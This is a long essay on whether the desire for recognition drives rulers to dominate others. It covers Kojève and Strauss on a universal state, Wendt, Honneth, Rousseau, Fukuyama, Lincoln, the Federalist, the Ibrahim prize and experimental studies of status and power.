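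Rulers need philosophers because they don't invent the idea of a universal state by themselves. Aristotle taught Alexander, Plato tried to advise Dionysius of Syracuse, and Spinoza advised the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt. Kojève thinks philosophers need rulers just as much. A philosopher who keeps his ideas to himself can't be sure that he isn't mad. If his friends agree with him, he has ruled out madness but not a prejudice that they all share. He therefore has to persuade more and more people, and eventually see whether his ideas work in politics. He has no time to govern, so he advises someone who does, and a tyrant is an attractive pupil because he can act at once. Philosophers usually don't explain how to get from the present situation to the one they recommend, so Kojève leaves this to intellectuals, who adapt the ideas for practical use.

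Kojève says that the tyrant and the philosopher who advises him both seek recognition, and he asks by what right anyone could deny this of the philosopher, since he necessarily gets it. But people necessarily get many things that they don't seek. A postman wears out his shoes, for example, but he doesn't walk in order to wear them out. Political success is also a poor test of whether the philosopher's ideas are true. Ten million citizens can share a prejudice, just as ten friends can, especially when the ruler who adopted those ideas also runs the schools.

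### Does wide recognition require wide rule?

The case for conquest depends on the sixth step, that people can recognise a ruler properly only if they belong to his state. Hegel himself is a counterexample, because he recognised Napoleon without being his subject. He saw Napoleon ride through Jena in October 1806, the day before the battle, and wrote to a friend that he had seen the world-soul on horseback.

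People may even admire a conqueror more for leaving. In 196 BC the Roman general Titus Flamininus, who had just defeated Macedon, announced at the Isthmian Games that the Greek cities were free. Plutarch says the grateful crowd nearly crushed him. Two years later he took his army home. The cities weren't entirely free, because Rome remained the strongest power in Greece. But Flamininus probably got more recognition from the Greeks by declining to govern them than he would have got by governing them.

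Kojève could defend the sixth step in three ways. A statesman's talent is for governing, so he may need somewhere to govern. A foreign king may also forbid his subjects to praise him. And if foreigners are slaves, they can't give him recognition that counts until someone changes their laws, which is easiest for whoever rules them. The third defence is the best because it uses Kojève's own fourth step. But a ruler could persuade the foreign king to free his slaves, or could free them himself and then leave.

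The fifth step is also weak, because someone can have no reason to refuse a person's recognition and still have no reason to seek it. A village doctor whose patients all respect her would be pleased if a stranger in Peru respected her as well, but she needn't travel there to win his respect. The wish for recognition is limitless only in someone who can't enjoy what he has while anyone refuses to recognize him. In the Book of Esther, Haman has wealth, sons and the highest place at the Persian court, and he says that all of it is worth nothing to him as long as Mordecai won't bow. A person like Haman would have a reason to extend his rule to everyone. But Haman builds a gallows for Mordecai and plans to kill his whole people, instead of raising Mordecai until his recognition counts.

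The earlier calculation, which multiplied each person's regard by her freedom, also applies to a ruler who did follow Kojève's advice. Suppose an independent foreigner gives him a regard of 3 and is completely free, so she contributes 3. If he conquers her country and governs it well, her regard rises to 5, but his police reduce her freedom to 0.5, so she contributes only 2.5. He gains from the conquest only if her freedom stays above 0.6 (3 ÷ 5), and he gains most if she is as free as before. But a subject who can safely despise her ruler, and vote him out, is no longer under his domination. The argument therefore gives the ruler a reason to want a very large state and also a reason not to dominate the people in it.

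A ruler who thought clearly and cared only about recognition might accept this. Kojève gives no reason to think that the men who build empires are like that. A ruler may conquer people to raise them and then find that he prefers their obedience. He may also put off raising them for decades by telling himself that they aren't ready.

### Strauss's replies

Strauss answered in a "Restatement", which he added to later editions of the book. One of his objections is that Kojève misdescribes the tyrant. Hiero wants people to love him and wants to stop being afraid. *The Long View*, a review of the book, contrasts Hiero, who worries about whether a boy at his court really loves him, with Simonides, who looks for approval only from competent judges, if at all. If Strauss is right, Kojève changed the subject when he replaced Xenophon's words for affection and happiness with "recognition" and "satisfaction",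 which he considered more precise.

The difference affects how far a ruler will extend his rule. People usually want love from those close to them, and Hiero could have had it without governing another city. A ruler who wants safety is less predictable, since he might make peace with his neighbours or conquer them before they conquer him. So the classical tyrant might still build an empire, but he would do so out of fear.

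Frost reports that Strauss also rejected the moral half of the argument. Strauss found nothing in classical or Biblical morality that encourages statesmen to extend their authority over all mankind to win everyone's recognition. Both moralities demanded strict self-restraint, and he thought it strange that Kojève had combined them into such a lax one. He also accused Kojève of assuming what he had to prove, because nobody can say that history is completing itself without already knowing how it ends.

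Strauss doubted that everyone in the final state would be satisfied, even if they had good reason to be, because people don't always act reasonably. He expected the most spirited men to be the least satisfied, because the state would leave them no great deeds to do. In a 1948 letter to Kojève, he wrote that great men of action want admiration, which the final state might not give them. Such men might revolt without a programme, just to do something worthy of a human being. Frost notes that this objection did not persuade Kojève, because a successful revolt would only restart history, which would then lead back to the same final state.

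Who governed in the meantime would still matter a great deal. Strauss believed that only a few people will ever become wise and that the wise don't want to rule, so an unwise man would probably head the world state. Strauss called him the Universal and Final Tyrant. Earlier tyrants controlled only part of the world, so their enemies could flee abroad. This tyrant's enemies would have nowhere to go, and Strauss added that modern technology and terror would let him find and suppress even the most modest efforts at independent thought. Strauss was thinking of the police states of his time, and advanced AI would presumably make such a search much easier.

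Frost suggests Strauss may have been thinking of a passage in Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. Gibbon observes that a modern European who displeased his king could flee to the next country, whereas the Roman Empire filled the known world and became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies.

Strauss was too sure that the world state could not be homogeneous. He argued that people differ by nature in wisdom and courage, so some will always rule over others. But people of very different abilities can have the same legal rights, as they already do in many countries. His point about refuge is much harder to answer because it doesn't require the state to start badly. If there is a 1% chance each decade that a tyrant takes over and makes himself impossible to remove, the chance that this happens within 500 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). In a world of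 many states, people could flee a tyranny for another state, and an enemy state might be strong enough to overthrow it.

### Kojève's last ruler

Kojève read a draft of the "Restatement" and replied in a letter of September 1950. He conceded that the final state would contain no human beings in the historical sense. Most people would be contented automata, occupied with sport, art and sex, and the state would lock up the sick ones. The tyrant would become an administrator. *Okay, who's heard of Alexander Kojeve?* (2012) quotes his description of this ruler as "a cog in the 'machine' fashioned by automata for automata".

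The phrase follows from the theory of law that Kojève worked out during the war in his *Outline of a Phenomenology of Right*. As Frost explains, Kojève thinks a legal situation exists when a disinterested third person intervenes to stop one person from preventing what another has a right to do. Kojève's test for whether the third person is disinterested is that anyone at all in his place would do the same. No judge in an existing state passes this test, because judges come from a particular society, a privileged group within it, and a particular time.

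Kojève concludes that the judge could truly be anyone only in a universal and homogeneous state. A universal state would contain only one society, and in a homogeneous state no group's interests would conflict with those of the rest. Nobody outside could attack such a state and nobody inside would want to overthrow it, so it would never change, and it would not matter when the judge lived. Kojève also defines politics by two divisions, between friends and enemies and between governors and governed. Both would disappear in this state, and officials would only have things to administer.

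If the head of the universal state is a clerk whom any other citizen could replace, he would have nothing to be tyrannical about, which answers the fear of a Universal and Final Tyrant. But a statesman was supposed to build this state because he would be satisfied only at its head. An ambitious man has little reason to build it if he would only become a clerk. He might still do so by mistake, or he might build most of it and stop before the last step.

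In his lectures Kojève said that, strictly speaking, only the head of the final state is fully satisfied, because everyone recognises him in particular. The other citizens are satisfied in the sense that any of them could become the head. This offers little to someone who wants to be recognised as superior. If eight billion people lived for eighty years each and the state had a new head every ten years, each citizen would have a one in a billion chance of becoming head. Kojève's citizens can be content with this only if they want recognition as equals.

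Kojève later described another outlet for the desire for recognition in a note to the second edition of his lectures. He wrote about Japanese theatre, the tea ceremony and what he called snobbery, which he thought had kept the Japanese human through centuries of peace. Frost reports that scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant this. If he was serious, he was admitting that people can compete for distinction without conquering anyone.

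Kojève and Strauss agree that a universal state might last forever, but for different reasons. Kojève thinks nobody would want to change it, while Strauss thinks nobody would be able to. The two states might be hard to tell apart from outside, because both would be quiet and the authorities in both would treat the few who complained as sick.

In the same letter, Kojève also played down the motives of rulers. He wrote that history leads to one result but that people are free to choose how they get there. He thought Russia would defeat the West and create the universal state if the West remained divided into capitalist nations, but that the West would defeat Russia and create the same state if it integrated its economies. Acting on a similar view in 1945, he had proposed in a memorandum that France and its allies form their own empire, because he thought the age of the nation-state was over.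 None of these routes requires a ruler who wants recognition from all mankind.

### A world state without a conqueror

Alexander Wendt, an American theorist of international relations, reached a similar conclusion in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), but his argument doesn't involve a tyrant. He applies Max Weber's definition of a state to the whole planet, so his world state is an authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Existing countries could remain within it and keep their own cultures and most of their own politics.

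Wendt argues that two forces push the world through five stages. People and groups struggle for recognition, and those who don't get it sooner or later fight for it. Meanwhile, military rivalry makes weapons more destructive, so leaving anyone unrecognised becomes increasingly dangerous. Each stage is unstable because it leaves some demand for recognition unmet.

| Stage | Who recognises whom | Why it doesn't last |
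|---|---|---|
| System of states | No state accepts another's right to exist | Any state may be conquered at any time |
| Society of states | States accept one another's sovereignty | They may still go to war, and individuals have no standing |
| World society | States also recognise individuals, and settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim if a state breaks the rules |
| Collective security | All states promise to defend each one | Any of them can withdraw its promise |
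| World state | A common authority enforces the recognition of states and individuals | Nothing inside it, in Wendt's view |

Wendt doesn't think a world empire could be the end of the process instead, because the conquered would lack recognition and keep struggling for it. Here he is closer to Hegel than to Kojève, whose empire-builders get a long way by force before equality is established. Wendt requires only that states grant one another legal standing, not that they admire what makes each of them special. His theory therefore doesn't support the claim that people seek to rule because they want others to recognise them as superior.

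Great powers are the obvious obstacle, because a country with the strongest army in the world already gets plenty of recognition and would have to give up its freedom to use that army. Wendt answers that weapons spread, so even weak and humiliated groups will eventually be able to do terrible damage to those who ignore them. This is plausible for some weapons and not for others. If a single state gained a lasting lead in military technology, its neighbours' resentment might do it very little harm, and a world empire could be stable after all. Destructive weapons could also lead to a catastrophic war that ended the process before it reached the last stage.

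It is also unclear how much the desire for recognition contributes to states' moving towards a common authority. If war became destructive enough, states that cared only about survival would also have a reason to accept one. To show that recognition matters, Wendt would need cases in which states were safe but moved towards a common authority because they were still unsatisfied.

Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt was best known for arguing that states make the international system what it is by how they treat one another, so a world without a common government can be friendly or hostile. If that is true, Shannon argued, leaders and peoples can also decline to make a world state, so it is only one of several possible futures. A theory in which a world state is inevitable leaves no room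 for human choice.

Wendt replied in *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005) that choice and inevitability are compatible. He had never denied that people's decisions affect which path the world follows and how long it takes. His claim, much like Kojève's remark to Strauss, was about where the paths lead. The reply is right as far as logic goes, since one can predict a traffic jam at eight in the morning even though every driver chooses freely when to leave home.

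But we can predict the traffic jam because we've seen thousands of them, and nobody has seen a world state form. So Wendt has to show that every alternative is unstable, including a permanent standoff between a few large blocs whose members are reasonably content with the recognition they get at home. He also allows the world to fall back to an earlier stage and start again. Because he sets no deadline, he could answer a critic who pointed to centuries of separate states by saying that the process wasn't finished.

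## Can people get recognition without ruling over others?

Most people who want recognition never try to govern anyone. A surgeon gets it from her colleagues and a darts champion from his club. If the desire for recognition sometimes leads to domination, something else must contribute. It might be a wish for superiority that only some people have, or a society in which people can hardly win esteem except by putting others beneath them. The difference matters because a society can change its institutions more easily than its members' characters.

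### Demands to be let in

Axel Honneth describes struggles for recognition mainly as demands for inclusion. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he distinguishes three things that people need from others. Love from family and friends lets a person trust her own needs and feelings. Equal rights let her respect herself as someone whose claims count. Esteem for her work or way of life lets her value what is particular to her. Others can injure her in each respect by using violence against her, denying her rights, or treating her way of life as worthless.

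Honneth thinks such an injury leads to a political struggle only if people see it as happening to a whole group. Suppose a factory pays a woman less than the man at the next machine. She may blame a spiteful foreman. But if she finds out that every woman there earns less, and the country's constitution makes men and women equal, she has allies and a principle to appeal to. The women can get equal pay without ruling over the men. Honneth counts the outcome of a struggle as progress if it extends recognition to more people or to more sides of their lives.

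That standard can be used to judge struggles, but not to predict which ones people will start. After the American Civil War, many white Southerners felt humiliated when freed slaves voted and held office, and some formed armed bands to take power back. Honneth can call their demand illegitimate because it excluded others. But they seem to have felt, much like the excluded groups he describes, that they had lost a standing society owed them. Whether people who feel disrespected demand equality or mastery over others seems to depend on what they think they deserve.

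Honneth also came to worry that recognition can keep people in subordinate positions. In his 2007 essay *Recognition as Ideology*, he considers a slave whose master praises his submissiveness and a housewife whose family praises her devotion. Even if the praise is sincere, it may make them content with a position they would do better to reject. So a ruler may sometimes dominate people more securely by giving them recognition than by demanding it from them.

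### Is society to blame?

Rousseau thought that amour-propre, the wish to stand well in comparison with others, arises only in society. The American philosopher Frederick Neuhouser argues in *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008) that equal standing in the eyes of others can satisfy this wish, although readers often take amour-propre to be plain vanity. A dinner guest who wants her host to treat her no worse than the other guests is comparing herself with them, but she can be content without anyone else doing worse. Neuhouser calls amour-propre "inflamed" when it takes harmful forms, such as the need to be superior, and he traces these forms to social arrangements that people could change.

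In Rousseau's account, the desire for recognition starts to become inflamed when people come to need one another's work and some own land while others have none. A poor man then has to please a rich one in order to eat, and the rich man gets used to deference. Everyone learns to admire wealth and rank, which people can have only by being ahead of someone else. Most people fail to get ahead, and those who succeed want more because they can be overtaken.

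Neuhouser finds the remedy in two books Rousseau published in 1762. In *Emile*, a tutor keeps a boy from comparing himself with others for as long as possible and teaches him to pity people before he can envy them. In *The Social Contract*, citizens make laws together that apply equally to all, which gives each citizen a standing that no rival can take away. Rousseau adds that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, or poor enough to have to sell himself.

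Rousseau didn't want to abolish distinction. In his later advice to the Poles, he proposed that public servants wear badges of gold, silver or steel according to rank, with steel for the highest. This would have given ambitious Poles something other than wealth to strive for.

The reading is attractive, but Rousseau also writes in *Emile* that amour-propre is never content and never could be, because it requires others to prefer us to themselves. Neuhouser has to treat this as a description of inflamed amour-propre. There is also some evidence that the wish for superiority survives in very equal societies. The anthropologist Richard Lee lived among !Kung hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), he describes buying them a huge ox for a feast and being told by everyone that it was a bag of bones. They talked this way about every large kill. One man explained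 that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, so they belittle his meat to cool his heart. The !Kung owned very little and had no rulers, but they still thought they had to work at keeping successful men modest.

### Fukuyama's outlets

In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama (1992) expected that some people would still want to be recognised as superior however equal their society became. He called this desire megalothymia and attributed it both to a tyrant who enslaves his neighbours and to a pianist who wants to be known as the foremost interpreter of Beethoven. In *You Can't Get This Without Making Somebody Else Feel Bad*, he told Fitch that megalothymia drove Lincoln and Churchill as well as Hitler and Stalin, and that it is less common than isothymia, the desire for equal recognition.

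Fukuyama thinks either desire could undermine liberal democracy. Isothymia does so when people try to abolish every unequal distinction. Communist governments undercut their own economies by trying to abolish economic inequality, and Fukuyama expects similar projects to fail because people differ in talent and beauty. But he notes that it took a century and a half to refute the premises of Marxism-Leninism. In *Identity* (2018), he adds that a demand for equality can turn into a claim to superiority. His example, in the conversation with Fitch, is German nationalism, which began as a call for a single German state and soon became a wish to dominate neighbouring countries.

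Fukuyama considers megalothymia the greater danger, partly because democracies need it. He expects that a country where nobody wanted to be better than anyone else would have little art, dull industry and poor government, and he doubts it could defend itself against more warlike neighbours. So he looks for outlets for megalothymia, which he compares to grounding wires that carry off surplus energy.

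Business is the most important way to get recognition without ruling over others. Someone as rich as Henry Ford can't spend his whole fortune on himself, and Fukuyama thinks that for such people money becomes a sign of their ability. Founders of large technology companies are a current example. A career in business can also keep an ambitious person out of politics and the army for a lifetime. Fukuyama contrasts this with ancient Athens, where trade brought no glory, so the ambitious Alcibiades went into politics and led the city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily. Fukuyama suggests that Alcibiades would have done better to build the first steam engine.

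Scientists can compete to master nature and to outdo one another. Politicians can compete in elections, where the winner has to please the voters and finds it hard to leave a personal mark on the country, except in foreign policy. Fukuyama thinks sport is the purest outlet for the desire for recognition, because its goals are arbitrary. Mountaineers recreate the danger and hardship of war to be the first to climb a peak, and once someone has climbed it, others try to be the first to do so without bottled oxygen.

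These outlets help because they give people more ways to be first. If a town of a hundred people has only one ranking, only one person can be at the top. If it also has a choir, a chess club and a football team, several people can be the best at something. This works only if the townspeople don't rank the pursuits themselves. If everyone thinks the mayor matters more than the best chess player, the chess player may start to want the mayor's job.

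A winner in one of these contests may also get better recognition than a tyrant, because her admirers are free to stop admiring her. In *Shaping Ends*, McCarney concludes from Hegel's account of the master that anyone who puts the struggle for recognition at the centre of history must envisage a classless society. But that follows only if unequal esteem always requires unequal standing. The pianist's audience can think she plays far better than they do and still be her equals before the law.

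Another reason business is a doubtful outlet is that wealth can pay for a political career. Marcus Licinius Crassus made a fortune in property and was the richest man in Rome, but when he was about sixty he started a war with Parthia and died in it. According to Plutarch, he envied the military glory of Pompey and Caesar. The ample recognition he had as a rich man wasn't enough for him, and he had the money to raise an army.

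Fukuyama doubted that the outlets would always be enough. He thought some people would want to risk their lives in earnest, and that people with no just cause left to fight for might fight against the just cause out of boredom. His main example is the summer of 1914, when crowds in Berlin and other capitals cheered for war after a century without a general European conflict. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the crowds didn't decide to go to war and many people didn't share their enthusiasm. Jeffrey Verhey's *The Spirit of 1914* (2000) found that in Germany the enthusiasm came largely from students and the urban middle class, while people in working-class districts and the countryside were often anxious or despondent.

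### When others have already held the office

Abraham Lincoln had a more specific worry about elections. In January 1838, as a 28-year-old Illinois legislator, he spoke to the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield. Mobs had recently hanged gamblers in Mississippi and burned a man to death in St Louis, and Lincoln asked how the country's political institutions might end.

Lincoln argued that ambition had at first helped to preserve America's political institutions. The founders wanted fame, and they could win it by proving that a people could govern itself. Once they had proved it, nobody else could win that fame. Lincoln thought that many able men would still be content with a seat in Congress or even the presidency. But an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon would not, because in those offices he would only be adding to monuments that others had built. Such a man would win distinction "whether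 at the expense of emancipating slaves, or enslaving freemen". Lincoln supposed that he would be just as willing to win it by doing good as by doing harm, but that if there was nothing left to build, he would tear down what others had built.

The man Lincoln describes wants to do something nobody has done, not just to be superior to the people around him, so elections would fail as an outlet for the people who most need one. This is a good reason not to rely on elections alone. It is less persuasive as a prediction that such a man will seize power, because he could also do something new outside politics. Charles Darwin, for example, became one of the most famous people in history without governing anybody.

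Americans also still had good things to do in politics. Four million people were enslaved when Lincoln became president in 1861, and much of his own fame comes from freeing them. The critic Edmund Wilson suspected that the young Lincoln had been describing himself.

Lincoln aimed his remedy more at followers than at leaders. He thought a would-be tyrant could succeed only if mob violence had already turned people against their government, so he urged Americans to revere the law and teach their children to revere it. In *Identity*, Fukuyama likewise says that leaders such as Hitler and Perón rose by taking up the resentments of ordinary people who felt that others disrespected their nation or way of life. So a leader's wish for superiority is much more dangerous when many people around him feel slighted.

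### Setting ambition against ambition

In number 51 of *The Federalist*, a series of essays that defended the proposed American Constitution in 1787 and 1788, James Madison argues that written limits on power won't hold unless officials have both the means and a personal motive to enforce them. The president can veto laws, the legislature has two chambers that check each other, and judges hold office permanently so that they needn't please whoever appointed them. Madison didn't expect voters to choose only modest leaders, and he wanted ambition to "counteract ambition". A senator who wants to be a great man has a reason to keep the Senate strong, because he would be less important in a weak one.

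The scheme's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to give up his ambition, but it assumes that an official's importance depends on the importance of his institution. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties broke this link early in American history. If a senator owes his seat to voters devoted to the president, his ambition gives him a reason to support the president even when doing so weakens the Senate.

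In Federalist No. 72, Alexander Hamilton opposes term limits for presidents, partly because of how they would affect ambitious men. He calls the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and argues that it leads a president to take on long and difficult projects only if he can hope to finish them. He also argues that an ambitious president who must give up his country's highest honour for good, however well he governs, will be more tempted to seize power than one who can stay by doing his job well. Hamilton also imagines half a dozen former presidents wandering among the people "like discontented ghosts".

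Hamilton may have been right about the temptation, but letting a president run again indefinitely is at least as dangerous, because he can use the office to make sure he wins. Americans eventually decided against Hamilton. The Twenty-second Amendment, which the states ratified in 1951 after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

People can also honour a leader for giving up power. George Washington earned enormous admiration by giving up his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. Lincoln's reasoning suggests that each leader who repeats the act earns less admiration for it, and few people remember James Monroe for leaving after two terms. But a custom of leaving on time needs only its first leader to act for the glory. Once leaving is normal, staying looks disgraceful, and later leaders need only want to avoid that shame. When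 Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, he failed to win his party's nomination, partly because many Republicans thought it improper to try.

### Paying rulers to leave

Mo Ibrahim, a telecoms billionaire born in Sudan, set up a prize that offers African leaders honour and money once they have left office. According to Africanews (2017), a winner must be a former head of state or government who won office democratically, served the term the constitution allowed, left within the last three years and showed exceptional leadership. The winner receives $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Arab News reports that a further $200,000 a year is available for ten years for good causes the winner supports.

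The prize committee often finds no winner. Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) counts seven awards since the launch in 2006, including an honorary one to Nelson Mandela. The others went to leaders from Mozambique, Botswana, Cape Verde, Namibia, Liberia and Niger. The committee made no regular award for twelve of the eighteen years through 2024: 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 and, according to Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025), 2024. MyJoyOnline explains that the award is a standard of excellence and not a "first prize", so being the year's best candidate is not enough to win it.

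One aim of the prize, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is to free leaders from the money worries that have led some of them to cling to power. The sums are large for an honest president. A winner who left office at 60 and lived to 85 would receive $8 million for himself, made up of $5 million over the first ten years and $200,000 a year for the next 15. But if he thought he had a one in five chance of winning, the prize would be worth about $1.6 million to him on average, and a corrupt ruler could steal more than that by staying in office.

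Withholding the prize makes it a greater honour for those who get it, and Ibrahim has said the foundation would lose its credibility if it lowered the bar. But withholding it also weakens the incentive, since a leader deciding whether to leave office can see that most of those who leave get nothing. The prize may do more for leaders who already meant to leave than for those who have to be persuaded. Its first regular winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, left the presidency in 2005, before the prize existed, so it can't have influenced him.

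To measure the prize's effect, a researcher would have to compare how often African leaders left office on time before and after 2006, and allow for changes in elections, foreign pressure and the risk of prosecution. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that recognition was the cause, because the prize combines honour with a pension. An award that carried no money would be a better test of whether recognition persuades leaders to leave.

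### Does Fukuyama's theory rule anything out?

Menand (2018), in *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History*, objects that Fukuyama uses the desire for recognition to explain Vladimir Putin, Black Lives Matter, Brexit, the Protestant Reformation and much else, and calls the whole attempt far-fetched. Menand is also unimpressed by the claim that the desire for status has a biological basis, since every feeling has some counterpart in brain chemistry.

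Breadth alone isn't a fault in a theory. Gravity explains both the tides and the fall of an apple. But the theory of gravity also rules out a great many things, and it is hard to name a political event that Fukuyama's two desires would rule out:

| What happens | How the theory explains it |
|---|---|
| A rich man stays in business | Business satisfied his megalothymia |
| A rich man goes into politics | Business did not satisfy his megalothymia |
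| A group wins equal rights and is content | It wanted equality |
| A group wins equal rights and wants supremacy | Its isothymia turned into megalothymia |
| A prosperous democracy stays calm | It recognises its citizens and gives the ambitious an outlet |
| A prosperous democracy is in turmoil | Some citizens feel slighted, or bored with equality |

McCarney finds a related problem in the 1992 book, where Fukuyama gives conflicting answers about whether liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition. In some passages, liberal democracy seems to satisfy that desire completely, because the state grants everyone rights. But near the end, Fukuyama says that no regime can satisfy everyone and that those who remain dissatisfied could restart history.

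In *Identity*, Fukuyama replies that his critics overlooked the question mark in the title of his original essay and didn't read the later chapters of the book, where he discussed people whom equality doesn't satisfy. He recalls citing Donald Trump as an ambitious man whose desire for recognition had been safely directed into business. He says Trump's later election as president is "not at all inconsistent" with his general argument.

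Fukuyama's reply answers critics who thought he had predicted permanent calm. He did say in 1992 that an excess of megalothymia was the likelier threat to democracy, though he thought America in particular was in more danger from complacent young lawyers. He was even more doubtful then than he now remembers, since he listed Trump's life, along with a mountaineer's and a president's, among those that might not satisfy the most spirited people. But "not inconsistent" is a low standard, because the theory would have fit just as well if Trump had stayed in property. Fukuyama also counted elections among the safe outlets, so a businessman who runs for president has only moved from one outlet to another. Trump's attempt to overturn his defeat in 2020 is better evidence that the outlet failed.

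Fukuyama's theory could be tested. If business draws ambitious people away from politics, then more members of a group should seek political or military power when a government shuts the group out of business, and fewer should when the government lets them in. A researcher could also measure how much young people want to be superior, and see whether those who later succeed in business or sport lose interest in ruling. If success made them more eager to rule, Fukuyama would be wrong that business and sport are outlets for this desire.

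Some of Fukuyama's evidence doesn't separate the desire for respect from the desire for power. He told Fitch that many Brexit voters accepted a likely loss of income in return for control over their country's borders, which he counts as a victory of thymos, the desire for recognition, over economics. The vote is good evidence that they wanted something besides money. But people who want to decide who enters their country want power as well as respect, and the vote doesn't show which mattered more to them.

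## Do experiments show that people who want status also want power over others?

People could vote for Brexit because they wanted respect for their country or because they wanted control of its borders, so the vote alone doesn't reveal their motive. An experimenter can separate the two motives by offering people esteem without control or control without esteem. Psychologists and economists have tried both, but mostly on different people, so they know more about how common each desire is than about whether the same people have both.

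### Do people want status for its own sake?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from many fields and concluded that it is. They count respect, admiration and voluntary deference as status, but not power, financial success or belonging. According to the review, people's happiness, self-esteem, and mental and physical health seem to depend on how much status others give them.

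This is good evidence that status matters to people, but not that they want it for its own sake. A respected doctor probably also has a secure job and useful friends, and these might be what keeps her happy. To find out whether she wants the respect itself, researchers need a situation in which it brings her nothing else.

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid people a flat wage for a task, so nobody earned more by coming first. People still worked harder on average when the experimenters told them how they ranked. Some also paid to sabotage other people's work or inflate their own results, which moved them up the ranking. Performance fell sharply once people could sabotage one another.

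Since a higher rank earned them nothing, those who paid for it apparently wanted it for its own sake, which supports the first claim in the chain. But those who paid to inflate their own scores knew that they hadn't earned their place, which makes them unlike Hegel's master, who can't enjoy recognition that he knows is worth little. Sabotaging people also differs from ruling them. A clerk who spoils a colleague's work rises above him in the ranking but still can't tell him what to do.

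Many people also seem to prefer being above others to being equal with them. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had the same status. In a national survey of 715 people, respondents tended to prefer having more status than others even if everyone's status, including their own, was lower in absolute terms. These results support the second claim, that some people want others to recognise them as superior, and suggest the wish is more common than Fukuyama thought. They are also a problem for Neuhouser's hope that equal standing can satisfy people, though perhaps not a serious one if those who want more esteem don't also want more rights.

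### Being feared and being admired

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people reach high rank by two routes, dominance and prestige. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, trace dominance to aggression, threats and intimidation, and prestige to competence or the ability to benefit others. Henrich and Gil-White thought that prestige developed because people learn by copying. A boy learns more if he can stay close to the best hunter in the camp, so he runs errands for the hunter and praises him in return for his company. The hunter gains high rank without threatening anybody, and his admirers can leave him for a better hunter.

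In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether dominance and prestige both bring influence. They gave groups of strangers a task to solve together, then had the members rate one another. People rated as dominant had more influence on the group, and so did people rated as prestigious. This was true whether the researchers asked group members, asked outside observers or measured how far each person had swayed the group. But the others liked the prestigious people and didn't much like the dominant ones. In a second study, people watched clips of these groups while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and they looked more at the dominant and prestigious members.

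The groups had no ruler and met only briefly, so a dominant person couldn't punish anyone much. Still, the result casts some doubt on the third claim in the chain, that people who want recognition as superior seek it by ruling. If admiration brings as much influence as fear and also makes a person liked, someone who wants to be admired has a good reason to become skilled and useful instead of threatening.

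Researchers disagree about whether the same people use both dominance and prestige, which is close to asking whether people who want status also want power over others. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of the subject, reports that Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the use of the two, while Jon Maner and Nicole Mead found a positive one. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues had peers judge how people behaved, while Maner and Mead were interested in what motivated people. Two students who both badly want to come first may go about it differently, one by studying and the other by bullying.

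The review also describes people who use dominance as relatively aggressive, disagreeable and manipulative, with more narcissism and psychopathy. Those who use prestige have higher self-esteem and are more agreeable and conscientious. They also want company more, watch other people's reactions more closely and worry more about being judged badly. If these findings are right, people who seek admiration tend to care more about what others think of them than people who intimidate others do. Narcissism is the exception, because it is associated with dominance even though narcissists usually want admiration very much.

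### Paying for power that brings nothing else

People might also want power for reasons that have little to do with status. In an influential experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people choose between making a decision themselves and delegating it to someone else. They also measured how much each person valued the gambles that resulted from keeping and from delegating the decision, when control was not at stake. The large majority valued the right to decide for its own sake, and would keep it even when they thought delegating would get them a somewhat better gamble.

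But the decision also affected the pay of the person making it, so these people may only have wanted to run their own affairs. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) describes a game without this motive. A player could pay a fixed fee to choose how much another player earned, from nothing to $16.30, and her choice didn't affect her own earnings. A substantial fraction of players accepted lower pay to get this power, and they valued it more when it gave them a wider choice.

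One might object that they simply wanted to be generous, or spiteful, and were paying for the result. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, found a neat way to rule this out. They also thought that Pikulina and Tergiman had measured the wish for more power instead of the wish to have any, because players in the earlier design always had some influence over others. Their experiment has two steps:

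1. A participant repeatedly chooses how to pay two strangers. One option gives each of them 2,000 points. The other gives one stranger 3,000 points and the second a smaller or larger amount, which the experimenters vary over ten rounds until they find the amount at which she doesn't mind which option the strangers get. For one person this might be 1,500 points.
2. She then meets the same two options again with two new strangers. She can choose between the options herself, or let another participant choose for her. The price of choosing herself varies from round to round, and in some rounds she is paid to do it.

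Someone who doesn't mind which option the strangers get has no reason to pay for the choice unless she wants to be the one who makes it. The choice is private, so it can't win her status.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people in six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico) and analysed the 1,514 whose point of indifference they could find. Of these, 41.4% paid to make the choice themselves, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid choosing. The results were similar among the 1,005 people whose choices in the first step were perfectly consistent. On average, people in Mexico paid more than three times as much as people in the United States, which fits Rousseau's suspicion that societies differ in how much they encourage such desires.

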